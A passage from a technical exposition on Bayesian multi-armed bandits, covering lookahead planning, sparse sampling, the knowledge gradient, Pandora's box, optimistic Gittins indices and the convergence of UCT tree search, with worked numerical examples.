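In the earlier two-pull example, one arm is known to pay 0.55 and the other is untried. With d = 1, the learn-everything estimate adds 0.651 to both scores, giving 1.151 for the untried arm and 1.201 for the known one, so the player wrongly takes the known arm. The commit-to-one-arm estimate gives the correct scores, 1.108 for the untried arm and 1.10 for the known one, because it includes the effect of the first result on the second choice.

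But the lower estimate can also suppress exploration. Suppose the known arm still pays 0.55 and the player's belief about the other arm is Beta(2, 3), with mean 0.4. One success would raise that mean only to 0.5, so a player who plans one pull ahead expects to return to the known arm whatever happens. They never try the other arm, even with a million pulls left, although it has a 24% chance of being better. Two successes would raise its mean to 0.571, so a player who plans two pulls ahead tries it whenever at least 42 pulls remain. An optimal player would also try it in those cases, and perhaps with fewer pulls left.

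A third option is a rollout, in which the player simulates a simple policy from each belief state at the edge and uses its average reward as the terminal value. This estimate is again too low, but less so if the simulated policy learns as it goes. If it matches the simulated policy's true value exactly, lookahead does at least as well as that policy. The main drawback is random noise. Under a uniform prior with γ = 0.9, the discounted total from a single untried arm has a standard deviation of about 3, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 900 simulated games for each belief state.

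Linear programming can also give an estimate that is never too low. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* avoids the joint belief state by treating each arm separately and keeping only a few constraints that link them. For a version of the bandit where the player can never return to an abandoned arm, the same calculation also yields a policy that earns at least nearly half of the optimum.

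### Learning the terminal value

The player can fit a function, such as a neural network, to values from earlier simulations instead of simulating afresh at every decision. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, study a sampling-based search that starts from such an estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, the search's value at the root is wrong by at most a fixed fraction of ε, which depends on the depth, plus a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of simulations. Fitting a new function to these better values and searching again improves the estimate further.

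For states described by D numbers, the method needs on the order of 1/ε^(D+4) samples to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better than 1/ε^(D+2) in the worst case. Two Beta beliefs take four numbers, so D = 4. Halving the error then multiplies the number of samples by about 256, and even the best possible method would need 64 times as many.

Efroni and colleagues analyse how such a value function improves over repeated rounds. In the basic scheme from *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the player finds the d-step lookahead policy for the current value function, calculates exactly what that policy earns, and uses the result as the next value function. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ^d. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for d = 1 and about 0.35 for d = 10.

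Calculating exactly what a policy earns takes a lot of computation, so in practice people usually simulate it for a few steps and add the old value function at the end. Efroni and colleagues found that this can make the estimate worse when d is greater than 1. With j simulated steps, the error can be multiplied by as much as γ^j + γ^d. This factor is 1.71 for γ = 0.9, j = 1 and d = 2, and they give a four-state example where an error of 10 grows to 17.1.

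In the example, one move pays 1.9 at once and nothing afterwards, while another pays 1 on every step and is worth 10 in total. A two-step search scores both moves at 1.9, so the player may choose the worse one. The worse move leads to a state that is worth 0 but has an old value of −10. The search corrects this value by looking further ahead, but the update still adds the old value at the end of the simulated step. The update should instead use the corrected values that the search has already calculated for the states one step below the root. The error then shrinks by a factor of γ^d per round again. Others had already used this update without the theory, for example in the chess program Giraffe.

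*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a policy that mixes all depths instead of using a fixed one. The weights decrease geometrically with depth, at a rate set by a number κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 the policy plans one step ahead, and at κ = 1 it is optimal. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.9, the error is multiplied by 0.47 each round, about the same as with a fixed depth of d = 7. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) extends the theory of lookahead to policy mirror descent, another family of learning methods.

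Some recent papers use the word "lookahead" in a different sense. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (2026) and *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (2026), the player receives advance information about what will happen, whereas a bandit player can only calculate possible outcomes.

### Sampling the future

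If rewards can take any value, as when they are normally distributed, even a single pull can lead to infinitely many belief states. Kearns and colleagues use sparse sampling to avoid this problem. The method needs only a simulator that returns a random reward and next state for any action.

From the current state, the player simulates each of the K actions C times, then repeats this from each resulting state down to depth d. They set the terminal values to 0 or to a better estimate, then work backwards, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the maximum over actions. With two arms, three samples and a depth of 4, the tree has (2 × 3)⁴ = 1,296 leaves.

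The number of possible states doesn't affect the amount of computation. The player only needs the average value of the next states, which is much easier to estimate from a few samples than the full range of states that could come next. If each average is wrong by at most λ, the error at the root is at most λ/(1−γ) plus γ^d times the error of the terminal value. The first term comes from sampling and stays roughly the same at any depth, while the second shrinks as the search gets deeper.

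The running time is of order (KC)^d. With two arms, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the proof uses a depth of 101 and about 9 × 10¹² samples per action, which gives a tree with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to its square root, but that is still far too long.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner that has only a simulator and must handle every possible problem. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree that has one reward hidden at a random end point, which the planner can find only by trial and error. For γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the tree has about 3.8 million end points. Success/failure bandits are much easier because many histories lead to the same belief state.

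*Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) adapts sparse sampling to Bayesian players. Ordinary sparse sampling simulates every arm equally often, including arms that are almost certainly bad. The Bayesian version adds one branch at a time until it reaches a fixed budget. For each branch, it starts at the root, chooses an arm by Thompson sampling from the current belief, simulates a result, updates the belief and repeats these steps until it adds a new branch. The player uses Thompson sampling only to grow the tree, and chooses the real pull by working backwards through it, with the highest mean times the number of pulls left as the terminal value.

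One test of Bayesian sparse sampling used five success/failure arms with horizons of up to 20 pulls, and averaged the results over at least 1,000 runs. Both Bayesian and ordinary sparse sampling earned more than Thompson sampling and other rules without lookahead, but the Bayesian version had little advantage over the ordinary one with the same budget. Results were similar for five arms with normally distributed rewards. The Bayesian version was clearly better when the player chose from a continuous range of actions with correlated rewards, where trying every action is impossible.

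Wang and colleagues compared the two methods only with other approximations, so their experiments don't show how close either came to the optimum. A problem with five success/failure arms and 20 pulls has about 30 million belief states, few enough for a computer to solve it exactly.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

The actual loss can rise with depth even though the error bound falls. Researchers first found this in the early 1980s, in artificial two-player games where deeper search led to worse moves, and named it lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that later work traced it to three conditions: many possible moves, neighbouring positions with very different values, and an evaluation that takes only a few distinct values.

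One cause is that a planner takes the maximum of uncertain estimates. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is too high with probability 3/4, so on average the planner overestimates the value of the choice by 0.5. A deeper search takes more of these maxima, and it can favour a branch only because that branch has more chances to be overestimated.

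Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that pathology can also occur when every evaluation is correct. They studied UCT, a search method that uses UCB1 scores to decide which branches to explore and averages the values it finds in each branch. In their hardest games, every wrong move at a winning position loses. With two moves per position, the average share of winning positions one level down is 1 after the right move and 0 after the wrong one, and this difference halves with each further level. If UCT explores too evenly, most of its evaluations come from deep levels, where the two averages are almost the same, so it can't tell the moves apart.

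UCT was run on 500 random games for each setting, with searches of 10 to 100,000 positions. When every wrong move lost, larger searches eventually made worse decisions for every branching factor, evaluation method and exploration bonus tested. When 90% of wrong moves lost, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large exploration bonus. At 50%, the effect almost disappeared. Ordinary minimax search, which backs up the best value instead of the average, had the same problem once about 70% of wrong moves lost. In 40–50% of the chess positions sampled, more than 90% of wrong moves lost, although chess engines generally benefit from deeper search.

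Researchers have also found pathology in problems with a single decision-maker, such as pathfinding. Bandits should be less prone to it because neighbouring belief states usually have similar values. For example, one more result changes the mean of a Beta(20, 20) belief by only about 0.012.

In more recent work, the main danger of deep search is an inaccurate model. The bound in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) multiplies the error of the terminal value by γ^d but adds up the model's errors over all d steps. *Look Before Leap* (2025) concludes from a similar bound that planning several steps ahead is worthwhile when the value function is less accurate than the model, and that looking only one step ahead is better otherwise.

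Experiments support this trade-off. In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), greater depth could help on tasks that require long-term planning, but learning was fastest when values were scaled down by a factor of 0.2 for each level deeper in the tree. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for controlling simulated robots, typically plans 16 actions ahead and uses a learned terminal value for the rest. Its performance suggests that very extensive search may eventually choose actions that score well because of errors in the model and the value function, rather than actions that are better.

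Time limits can also make a deep search worse, even with a perfect simulator. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) tests a planner that searches over belief states, as a bandit player does. With a small planning budget, such as one second per decision, a deeper tree leaves fewer samples for each estimate. The planner performed best at a depth of roughly the number of steps the task would take without randomness.

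For a Bayesian bandit player, the model is the prior. If the prior is right, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of every result in the tree, so greater depth adds no model error. A wrong prior makes the probabilities wrong throughout the tree. For example, a player who starts from Beta(1, 9) for an arm that succeeds half the time assigns probability 1/220, or about 0.5%, to three successes in a row, when the true figure is 12.5%. Only real pulls of the arm can correct this error, because the simulated results in a deeper search come from the same prior.

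## Rules that look only one or a few pulls ahead

The knowledge gradient rule plans for one more pull, followed by a commitment to the arm with the highest mean. Only the next reward is uncertain, so the calculation needs no search tree and often reduces to a formula. As Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) recount in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, Gupta and Miescke introduced the rule for problems where the player first tests the options and then chooses one. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed its theory, and Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted it to bandits, where every test also earns a reward.

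### The knowledge gradient

The score of arm i is

current mean of arm i + H·νᵢ,

where νᵢ is the amount by which one pull of arm i is expected to raise the highest mean among all the arms. The multiplier H converts this gain per pull into a total. It is γ/(1−γ) for discounted rewards without end, and m−1 for a player with m pulls left and no discounting. The rule isn't an index policy, because νᵢ depends on how good the other arms look.

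Suppose the player's belief about an arm is normal with standard deviation σ, and single rewards have standard deviation w around the true mean. One more pull shifts the mean of the belief by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation

σ̃ = σ²/√(σ² + w²).

If the arm's current mean differs from the best of the others by g, in either direction, then

ν = σ̃·φ(g/σ̃) − g·Φ(−g/σ̃),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For example, let one arm be known to pay 0.5, and let the player's belief about another have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with w = 1. Then σ̃ is 0.71 and ν is 0.100. At γ = 0.9, H is 9, so the unknown arm scores 0.90 against 0.5 for the known one, and the player tries it.

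Expected improvement is a closely related rule for cases where one look reveals an option's value exactly. It scores the option by the average amount by which its value will exceed the best value in hand, minus the cost of looking. Scully and Terenin describe it as a standard approach in Bayesian optimization, the search for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate.

Both rules treat the next observation as the last. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2023) notes that one-step rules are in general optimal only when a single round remains.

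### When one more pull looks worthless

If the unknown arm's rewards in the example have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, a single reward hardly moves the player's belief and is very unlikely to lift the estimated mean from 0 to above 0.5. The table shows the expected gain per later pull if the player tries the arm several times before deciding.

| Trial pulls | Expected gain per later pull |
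|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000005 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 0.161 |
| no limit | 0.198 |

With a million pulls left, the knowledge gradient gives the unknown arm a score of about 0.005, so the player takes the known arm. The player then makes the same choice at every later pull and never learns anything about the unknown arm. Yet trying the unknown arm 400 times would lower the expected reward by only 200 during the trial and add about 161,000 over the rest of the game.

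Ten trial pulls here are worth more than a million times as much as one, so the value of information doesn't always show diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this observation to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984 and finds that it depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, while another almost never does. A bandit player naturally measures information in pulls, and the first few can be nearly useless. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* considers a player who has a limited number of tests and must then choose one of many identical-looking options. The player often does better to ignore some options completely, because spreading the tests evenly may leave too few per option to change the decision.

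For success/failure arms, the knowledge gradient is exactly zero when no single result could change which arm has the highest mean, as with the Beta(2, 3) arm in the previous section. Edwards and colleagues call an arm dominated if another arm has both a higher mean and less data behind it, which makes the other arm better for both earning and learning. They prove that these zeros can make the rule choose a dominated arm, which the Gittins policy never does.

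In a simple case from their proof, the beliefs are Beta(1, 2) for arm 1 and Beta(1, 3) for arm 2, with means 1/3 and 1/4. A failure on arm 1 would lower its mean only to 1/4, equal to arm 2's, so ν₁ = 0. A success on arm 2, which has probability 1/4, would raise its mean to 2/5, which is 1/15 above arm 1's, so ν₂ = 1/4 × 1/15 = 1/60. At γ = 0.9 the scores are 0.333 for arm 1 and 0.25 + 9/60 = 0.40 for arm 2, so the player pulls arm 2. The Gittins index is higher for arm 1, at 0.500 compared with 0.380 for arm 2.

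If arm 2 then succeeds, the rule switches to arm 1. Arm 2's mean is now 2/5, and a failure would only bring it level with arm 1, so ν₂ drops to 0. A success on arm 1 would now raise its mean to 1/2, which makes ν₁ = 1/30 and arm 1's score 0.633. However, Berry and Fristedt proved that an optimal player always stays with an arm after a success, both for fixed horizons and for endless discounted play.

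With normal rewards, any result is possible, so ν is never exactly zero for an arm whose mean the player doesn't know. Edwards and colleagues found that the rule doesn't pull dominated arms in this case. They also found no performance advantage with correlated arms that would make up for the extra computation, although advocates of the knowledge gradient had stressed that it can handle such arms.

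One remedy is to apply the one-step calculation to each arm separately, against a known arm that pays λ, and use the break-even λ as the score. Edwards and colleagues develop an index heuristic of this kind that performed well in their experiments, including on problems where no index policy is optimal. For an arm with a uniform prior at γ = 0.9, the player pulls once, then stays with the arm after a success or takes λ after a failure. The break-even equation is λ = 0.05 + 0.9·(½·⅔ + ½·λ), which gives λ = 0.636, compared with an exact index of 0.703. The score can never exceed the index, because committing after one pull is only one of the player's possible plans.

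### Pandora's box

One-step lookahead can also fail when a single look reveals an option's exact value. In Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, the player pays to open boxes, sees what each one contains, and keeps the contents of one open box. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the player already has 10 in hand. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Each box costs 1 to open.

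The player keeps the 10 if a box turns out to be empty, so the expected improvement is ½·(14−10) − 1 = 1 from opening box 1 and ⅕·(18−10) − 1 = 0.6 from opening box 2. One-step lookahead therefore opens box 1, even though each box taken alone is worth less than 10 (7 − 1 = 6 for box 1 and 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 for box 2).

If the first box is empty, the other is still worth opening, and if it isn't, the player should stop. The two possible orders give

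box 1 first: ½·14 + ½·10.6 − 1 = 11.3

box 2 first: ⅕·18 + ⅘·11 − 1 = 11.4

where 10.6 and 11 are the values of continuing with the second box. Box 2 should come first.

The order matters only when at least one box is full. With probability 0.4, only box 1 is full, and opening it first saves 1. With probability 0.1, only box 2 is full, and opening it first saves 1. Both are full with probability 0.1. In that case, a player who opens box 1 first stops at 14, while one who opens box 2 first pays the same single fee and keeps 18, which is 4 more, or 0.4 on average. Opening box 2 first therefore gains 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average. Expected improvement leaves out the 0.4 gained when both boxes are full, because it compares each box with the 10 in hand and does not count what the player would give up by stopping after the first box.

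The Gittins index of a box is the amount in hand at which opening it breaks even. For box 1, ½·(14−G) = 1 gives G = 12. For box 2, ⅕·(18−G) = 1 gives G = 13. With 12.5 in hand, box 2 is worth opening but box 1 is not. A player who finds 14 in box 1 will skip box 2, so the player should start with box 2, which remains worth opening at higher amounts.

Scully and Terenin's general formula for the optimal total, used in the proof of Gittins' theorem, confirms this. The formula caps the contents of each box at its index, so box 1 counts as 12 or nothing and box 2 as 13 or nothing. The optimal total is the expected value of the largest capped amount, counting the 10 in hand, which is ⅕·13 + ⅘·(½·12 + ½·10) = 11.4. One-step lookahead loses only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin cite an example by Singla showing that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

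### The optimistic Gittins index

In Pandora's box, the index gives the right order for opening the boxes by measuring how good an alternative would have to be to match each one, but in a bandit it usually takes a long calculation. Farias and Gutin shorten the calculation by looking only d pulls ahead on a single arm and then assuming that the player learns the arm's true mean. They call the result the optimistic Gittins index.

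As in the ordinary definition, the player compares the arm with a known payment of λ per pull. They must pull the arm at least once, and can then take λ forever at any point. If they reach the d-th pull, they learn the true mean θ, and receive whichever of λ and θ is higher on every later pull. The score is the λ that solves

λ/(1−γ) = max over 1 ≤ τ ≤ d of E[X₁ + γX₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·X_τ + γ^τ·R/(1−γ)],

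where τ is the number of pulls before stopping, and R is λ if τ < d and the higher of λ and θ if τ = d.

In the earlier discussion of terminal values, assuming that the player learns everything at the edge of the lookahead discouraged exploration, because the player would learn everything whichever arm they pulled. Here the player learns the arm's mean only by pulling that arm, so the assumption raises the score and encourages exploration.

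With d = 1, the equation reduces to

λ = E[θ] + γ·E[max(λ−θ, 0)].

For a uniform prior, the last expectation is λ²/2. At γ = 0.9 this gives λ = ½ + 0.45λ², whose solution between 0 and 1 is 0.760. The exact index, 0.703, is almost midway between this score and the 0.636 from committing after one pull.

With d = 2, the best plan is to take λ after a failure and pull again after a success. A success leads to the belief Beta(2, 1), under which the higher of λ and θ averages ⅔ + λ³/3. The equation becomes

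10λ = 0.5 + 0.9·[½·10λ + ½·(⅔ + 9·(⅔ + λ³/3))],

or 5.5λ = 3.5 + 1.35λ³, and the score falls to 0.733. Farias and Gutin calculate 0.721 for d = 3 and 0.712 for d = 5.

They prove that the score never rises with d and that it converges to the Gittins index. A player who knows θ can at best receive the higher of λ and θ on every later pull, so learning θ later cannot raise the player's total. The advantage over a real player also starts only after d pulls, so discounting multiplies it by γ^d.

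An error of 0.057 in the score matters only if it changes the order of the arms. Farias and Gutin list the scores for the sixteen Beta beliefs with both parameters between 1 and 4. At γ = 0.9, the d = 1 score ranks all sixteen in the same order as the Gittins index. At γ = 0.95 the orders also agree, except that two beliefs tie to three decimal places.

For a given λ, looking d pulls ahead on a success/failure arm takes on the order of d² computational steps. The player then adjusts λ until the two sides of the equation are equal. When d = 1, their implementation solves the equation with Newton's method in about ten iterations.

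### A discount factor that rises with time

A player with a fixed γ can settle permanently on a worse arm and lose an amount proportional to n, no matter how accurate the index is. Farias and Gutin therefore set γ = 1 − 1/t at pull t. This makes the effective horizon t, so the player always plans for about as many future pulls as it has already made.

They first tested the idea on the exact Gittins index, with a discount factor that changes only when t doubles. Under the conditions that a theorem by Lai places on the prior, they proved that the Bayesian regret is at most of order (ln n)⁴, compared with (ln n)² for the best possible rule. The proof relies on the fact that discounting is equivalent to ending the game at a random time. A game with γ = 1 − 1/T lasts T pulls on average and continues beyond T with probability at least about 1/4. The regret over exactly T pulls is therefore at most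 about four times the regret over the random horizon, for which the Gittins policy is optimal. Adding up the regret from the periods between doublings produces the extra logarithms.

Their main theorem concerns the optimistic index with success/failure arms and a uniform prior. For any fixed d and any ε > 0, the regret at fixed means satisfies

R(n) ≤ (1+ε)²·Σ Δᵢ·ln n/kl(μᵢ, μ*) + C

once n is large enough, where the sum runs over the worse arms and C depends on ε, d and the means. Since ε can be as small as we like, the rule reaches the Lai–Robbins constant. Even a player who looks only one pull ahead has the best possible long-run growth in regret.

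The case d = 1 shows why. With γ = 1 − 1/t, the equation for the score can be rearranged as

E[max(λ−θ, 0)] = t·E[max(θ−λ, 0)].

The player chooses λ so that the expected shortfall of θ below λ is t times its expected excess above λ. For an untried arm with a uniform prior this gives λ = √t/(1+√t), or 0.909 at pull 100 and 0.990 at pull 10,000. For an arm with N pulls and average reward x, the expected excess above λ shrinks roughly like e^(−N·kl(x, λ)). The score is therefore close to the λ at which N·kl(x, λ) = ln t, which is the KL-UCB score.

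At ordinary horizons, the optimistic score is lower than the confidence bounds. For the earlier arm with 5 successes in 100 pulls, the optimistic score with d = 1 is 0.156 at pull 10,000, compared with 0.18 under Bayes-UCB and 0.20 under KL-UCB.

The proof has two parts, as for UCB. First, the best arm's score is rarely too low. For any level below μ*, the probability that the score is under that level at pull t is of order 1/t^(1+h) for some positive h. These probabilities have a finite sum, so such failures add only a constant to the regret. Farias and Gutin prove this for d = 1 and extend it to larger d one step at a time. Second, once a worse arm has slightly more than ln n/kl(μᵢ, μ*) pulls, its score exceeds a level just below μ* only if its average is misleadingly high, and the expected number of times this happens is also bounded. Proving this second part for d = 1 is enough, because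 the scores for larger d are lower.

They add that the same technique would prove that Bayes-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins constant when its tuning constant c is 0, the value that had worked best in simulations. Their own theorem still holds if the discount factor is 1 − 1/(t+α) for a positive constant α, which makes the player explore more.

The theorem doesn't cover the exact Gittins index with the same rising discount factor, although that index is the limit of the optimistic scores as d grows. The constant C and the required horizon both depend on d, and they might grow without limit as d does, because the proof's bounds weaken with each increase in depth. Farias and Gutin strongly suspect from their simulations that the exact index also reaches the Lai–Robbins constant, but they don't prove it.

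### Giving the player too much information

The optimistic index uses information relaxation, a method that Brown, Smith and Sun set out in general form in 2010. A player given extra information can always ignore it, so the best they can achieve is an upper bound on what a player without it can achieve. Russo used the method to prove that Gittins indices resemble upper confidence bounds, and credits Farias and Gutin's algorithm for the idea. His upper bound is their index with d = 1, applied to normal rewards.

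Such bounds are useful because computing them doesn't require solving the original problem. If a simple rule earns 98 on average in simulation and the relaxed player earns 100, the rule is within 2% of the optimum.

However, a relaxed player may know far too much. In the earlier two-pull example, one arm gives a reward of 0.55, the other has a uniform prior, and the optimal expected total is 1.108. Suppose the player sees the untried arm's first reward in advance. If it is a success, they collect it and pull the same arm again, for an expected total of 1.667. If it is a failure, they pull the known arm twice, for 1.10. The average is 1.383, well above the optimum.

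Brown, Smith and Sun reduce this gap with a penalty for using the extra information. In the example, trying the arm first leads to a total of 1.667 after a success and 0.55 after a failure, so its average is 1.108. If a player tries the arm, we can subtract 0.558 from their total when they have foreseen a success and add 0.558 when they have foreseen a failure. Trying the arm is then worth 1.108 in either case, compared with 1.10 for the known arm, so seeing the future no longer helps and the bound is exact. The penalty averages zero for a player without advance knowledge, so it never pushes the bound below the optimum. The ideal penalty depends on the value function, which the player can't compute, so in practice one uses an approximation. Farias and Gutin instead tighten their bound by delaying the information.

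Min, Maglaras and Moallemi built bandit rules from the same method in 2019. Before each pull, the player samples a possible future, including every reward, from their current belief and works out the best sequence of pulls for that future after penalties. They make the first pull in that sequence, then repeat the process. If the penalty removes only the luck in individual rewards, the best sequence is to pull the arm with the highest sampled mean every time, so the rule is Thompson sampling. With the ideal penalty, the rule is Bayes-optimal. Rules with intermediate penalties account for the number of pulls left, which Thompson sampling ignores, but they need more computation.

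### Formulas for the index

For normal rewards, the player can avoid solving an equation altogether. If the belief about the mean has standard deviation σ and single rewards have standard deviation w, the index is approximately

mean + w·√(ln(1/γ))·b(s), with s = σ²/(w²·ln(1/γ)),

so a single curve b covers every case. The variable s compares the player's uncertainty with what they could learn within the effective horizon. Chang and Lai's expansion gives b only when s is large. Brezzi and Lai published a simple approximation for the whole range in 2002, and Chick and Gans fitted a new one in 2009:

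| Range of s | b(s) |
|---|---|
| up to 1/7 | s/√2 |
| 1/7 to 100 | exp(−0.02645·(ln s)² + 0.89106·ln s − 0.4873) |
| above 100 | √s·√(2 ln s − ln ln s − ln 16π) |

The last line is Chang and Lai's expansion. The pieces don't join exactly. At s = 100, the middle formula gives a bonus of 2.12σ and the expansion gives 1.94σ.

Yao's correction for a player who can stop only between pulls still applies. For general w, it subtracts 0.583·σ²/√(σ²+w²) and matters most when the player has little data.

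The same formulas give a rough index for other rewards if the player inserts the variance of their belief and the expected variance of a single reward. For a success/failure arm with a uniform prior, these variances are 1/12 and 1/6. At γ = 0.9, the Chick–Gans formula gives 0.806, and Yao's correction lowers it to 0.709, close to the exact 0.703. The corrected formula is less accurate after one success or one failure. It gives 0.817 for Beta(2, 1) and 0.484 for Beta(1, 2), while the exact indices are 0.800 and 0.500. A normal approximation treats the belief as symmetric, but Beta(2, 1) has its long tail on the low side and Beta(1, 2) on the high side.

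A good formula for the index at a fixed γ doesn't guarantee low regret. Farias and Gutin found that Brezzi and Lai's formula led to higher regret than their own score for both normal and success/failure arms. However, a different closed-form approximation for normal arms slightly beat the d = 1 score. Baas and colleagues also mention a numerical approximation by Lattimore, which fits the index for normal rewards with quadratic splines. Like the formulas above, it assumes the player knows the variance of the rewards.

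## Upper confidence bounds inside tree search

Planning by simulation contains its own bandit problem. Each simulation takes computing time, so the player has to decide which actions to simulate next. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed using UCB1 to make this choice. Their method, UCT ("UCB applied to trees"), treats every state in the search tree as a separate bandit whose arms are the actions available there. UCB1 chooses which simulated future to examine, and the player makes a real pull only after the search ends.

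Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted to avoid the work that sparse sampling wastes by simulating every action equally often. If a search could ignore half the actions at every level of a tree of depth d, it would do 2^d times less work, or about 1,000 times less for d = 10.

### The four steps of UCT

UCT repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Selection.** The planner starts from the current state and moves down the tree. In each state it takes the action with the highest score, which is the action's average simulated total plus c·√(ln t/s), where t is the number of visits to the state and s the number of times the planner has taken that action there. It tries every action once before repeating any.
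2. **Expansion.** When the planner reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds that state.
3. **Simulation.** From the new state, it plays on with some simple policy, such as random actions, or uses an approximate value function instead.
4. **Backup.** It adds the resulting total to the average of every action it took on the way down.

The player then takes the root action with the highest average. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total over d steps can be as large as d, so Kocsis and Szepesvári multiply UCB1's bonus by d.

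Exact planning backs up the value of the best action in each state, but UCT backs up an average over everything it has tried, including the mistakes. This can put the actions in the wrong order at first. In the earlier two-pull example, starting with the untried arm is worth 1.108 and starting with the known arm 1.10. If the planner has so far tried both second pulls equally often in every state, the averages are about 1.025 for the untried arm and 1.075 for the known one. As the planner learns which second pull is better after each result and simulates it more often, the averages rise towards 1.108 and 1.10, and the untried arm moves into first place.

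### Which regret matters

A bad result in a simulation does not harm the player, so the relevant measure is simple regret, the expected difference between the value of the best action and the value of the action the player finally takes. UCB1 instead limits cumulative regret, the kind discussed so far.

The two goals favour different allocations. Suppose two actions succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and the player has 1,000 simulations. If both averages equal the true means, UCB1 gives about 250 simulations to the worse action. If these counts were fixed in advance, the worse action would have the higher average about 0.3% of the time. An equal split would reduce this to 0.07% but give the worse action twice as many simulations.

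Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, consider rules for pure exploration more appropriate in theory, but they use UCT because it has worked so well. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best tree search for a player who decides one move at a time. One alternative is sequential halving, which divides the simulations equally among the remaining actions, drops the worse half, and repeats. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (2017), a version for trees improved on UCT in some experiments.

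Below the root, however, cumulative regret matters because UCT estimates a state's value by the average total obtained from it. This average falls short of the true value by the regret per visit, plus any error in the value of the best action there. Under UCB1 the regret per visit shrinks towards zero, which it would not do under a rule that tried every action equally often.

### The gap in the original proof

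Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof works upwards from the deepest decisions, where an action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution and Hoeffding's inequality justifies the logarithmic bonus. They then argue that the average reward under UCB1 also stays close to its mean, except with exponentially small probability. If so, the same kind of bonus would work one level up, and so on to the root. They concluded that after n simulations the error in the root's expected value is of order (ln n)/n, and that the probability of choosing the wrong action falls polynomially in n.

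The step from one level to the next is wrong. Above the deepest level, each simulated total comes from a policy that is still changing, so the totals are neither independent nor identically distributed. Shah and colleagues trace the error to a lemma in a companion paper that requires a form of independence the totals don't have.

A more careful proof probably couldn't establish the claim. In 2009, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed that even in an ordinary bandit, the probability of large regret under UCB falls only polynomially with the size of the regret. Salomon and Audibert proved in 2011 that no rule can achieve exponential decay in general without knowing the horizon. The slow decay comes from the unlucky start described earlier. In a tree, the rule at the state above has only the average to go on, and a low average could come from bad luck further down or from a bad action.

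Every action still gets visited without end, so the gap concerns how fast UCT converges more than whether it does.

### A bonus that grows like a power

Shah and colleagues repair the proof with a larger bonus. They assume that the sum of an action's first s simulated totals differs from s times its long-run average by more than z·√s with probability at most β/z^ξ, where β and ξ are constants. This is a much weaker requirement than Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the failure probability below 1/t^α at visit t, the player needs z = β^(1/ξ)·t^(α/ξ). With α = ξ/4, the bonus is

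β^(1/ξ)·t^(1/4)/√s.

Inverting an exponential tail in the same way gives the logarithm in UCB1, whereas a power-law tail gives a power of t. Shah and colleagues prove that the average reward under this rule satisfies an assumption of the same form, with a smaller ξ, so the same argument applies at the next level up the tree.

This proves the error bound mentioned earlier for a search to a fixed depth d. If the approximate value function at the bottom is wrong by at most ε₀, the expected estimate at the root is wrong by at most

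δ·ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where n is the number of simulations and δ = γ^d. More simulations reduce only the second term.

The constants make the theorem hard to use directly. Each level reduces ξ to ξ/4 − 1, so a search of depth 10 needs a ξ above 2.4 million at the deepest level. If β comes from Hoeffding's inequality and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bonus there is about 470·t^(1/4)/√s. If two actions are visited equally often, the bonus stays above 1 for the first 200 billion visits.

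### A chain that defeats the search

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) presents a simple problem that UCT takes an extremely long time to solve. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an error in the earlier paper's calculation for rewards between 0 and 1.

The player moves along a chain of d steps and can leave at any step. The reward for leaving is 1 − 1/d at the first step, 1 − 2/d at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. Reaching the end without leaving gives a reward of 1. With d = 40, the first three rewards for leaving are 0.975, 0.95 and 0.925. Until the search first reaches the end, every reward it has found further along the chain is lower than the reward for leaving now.

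Consider the bonus t^(1/4)/√s, which has the same form as in the repaired proof. Let mⱼ be the number of visits to the state after j steps, up to the moment when the search is about to reach the end for the first time. Continuing to state j has so far paid at least 1/d less than leaving just before it. The search continues only if the bonus makes up the difference, so

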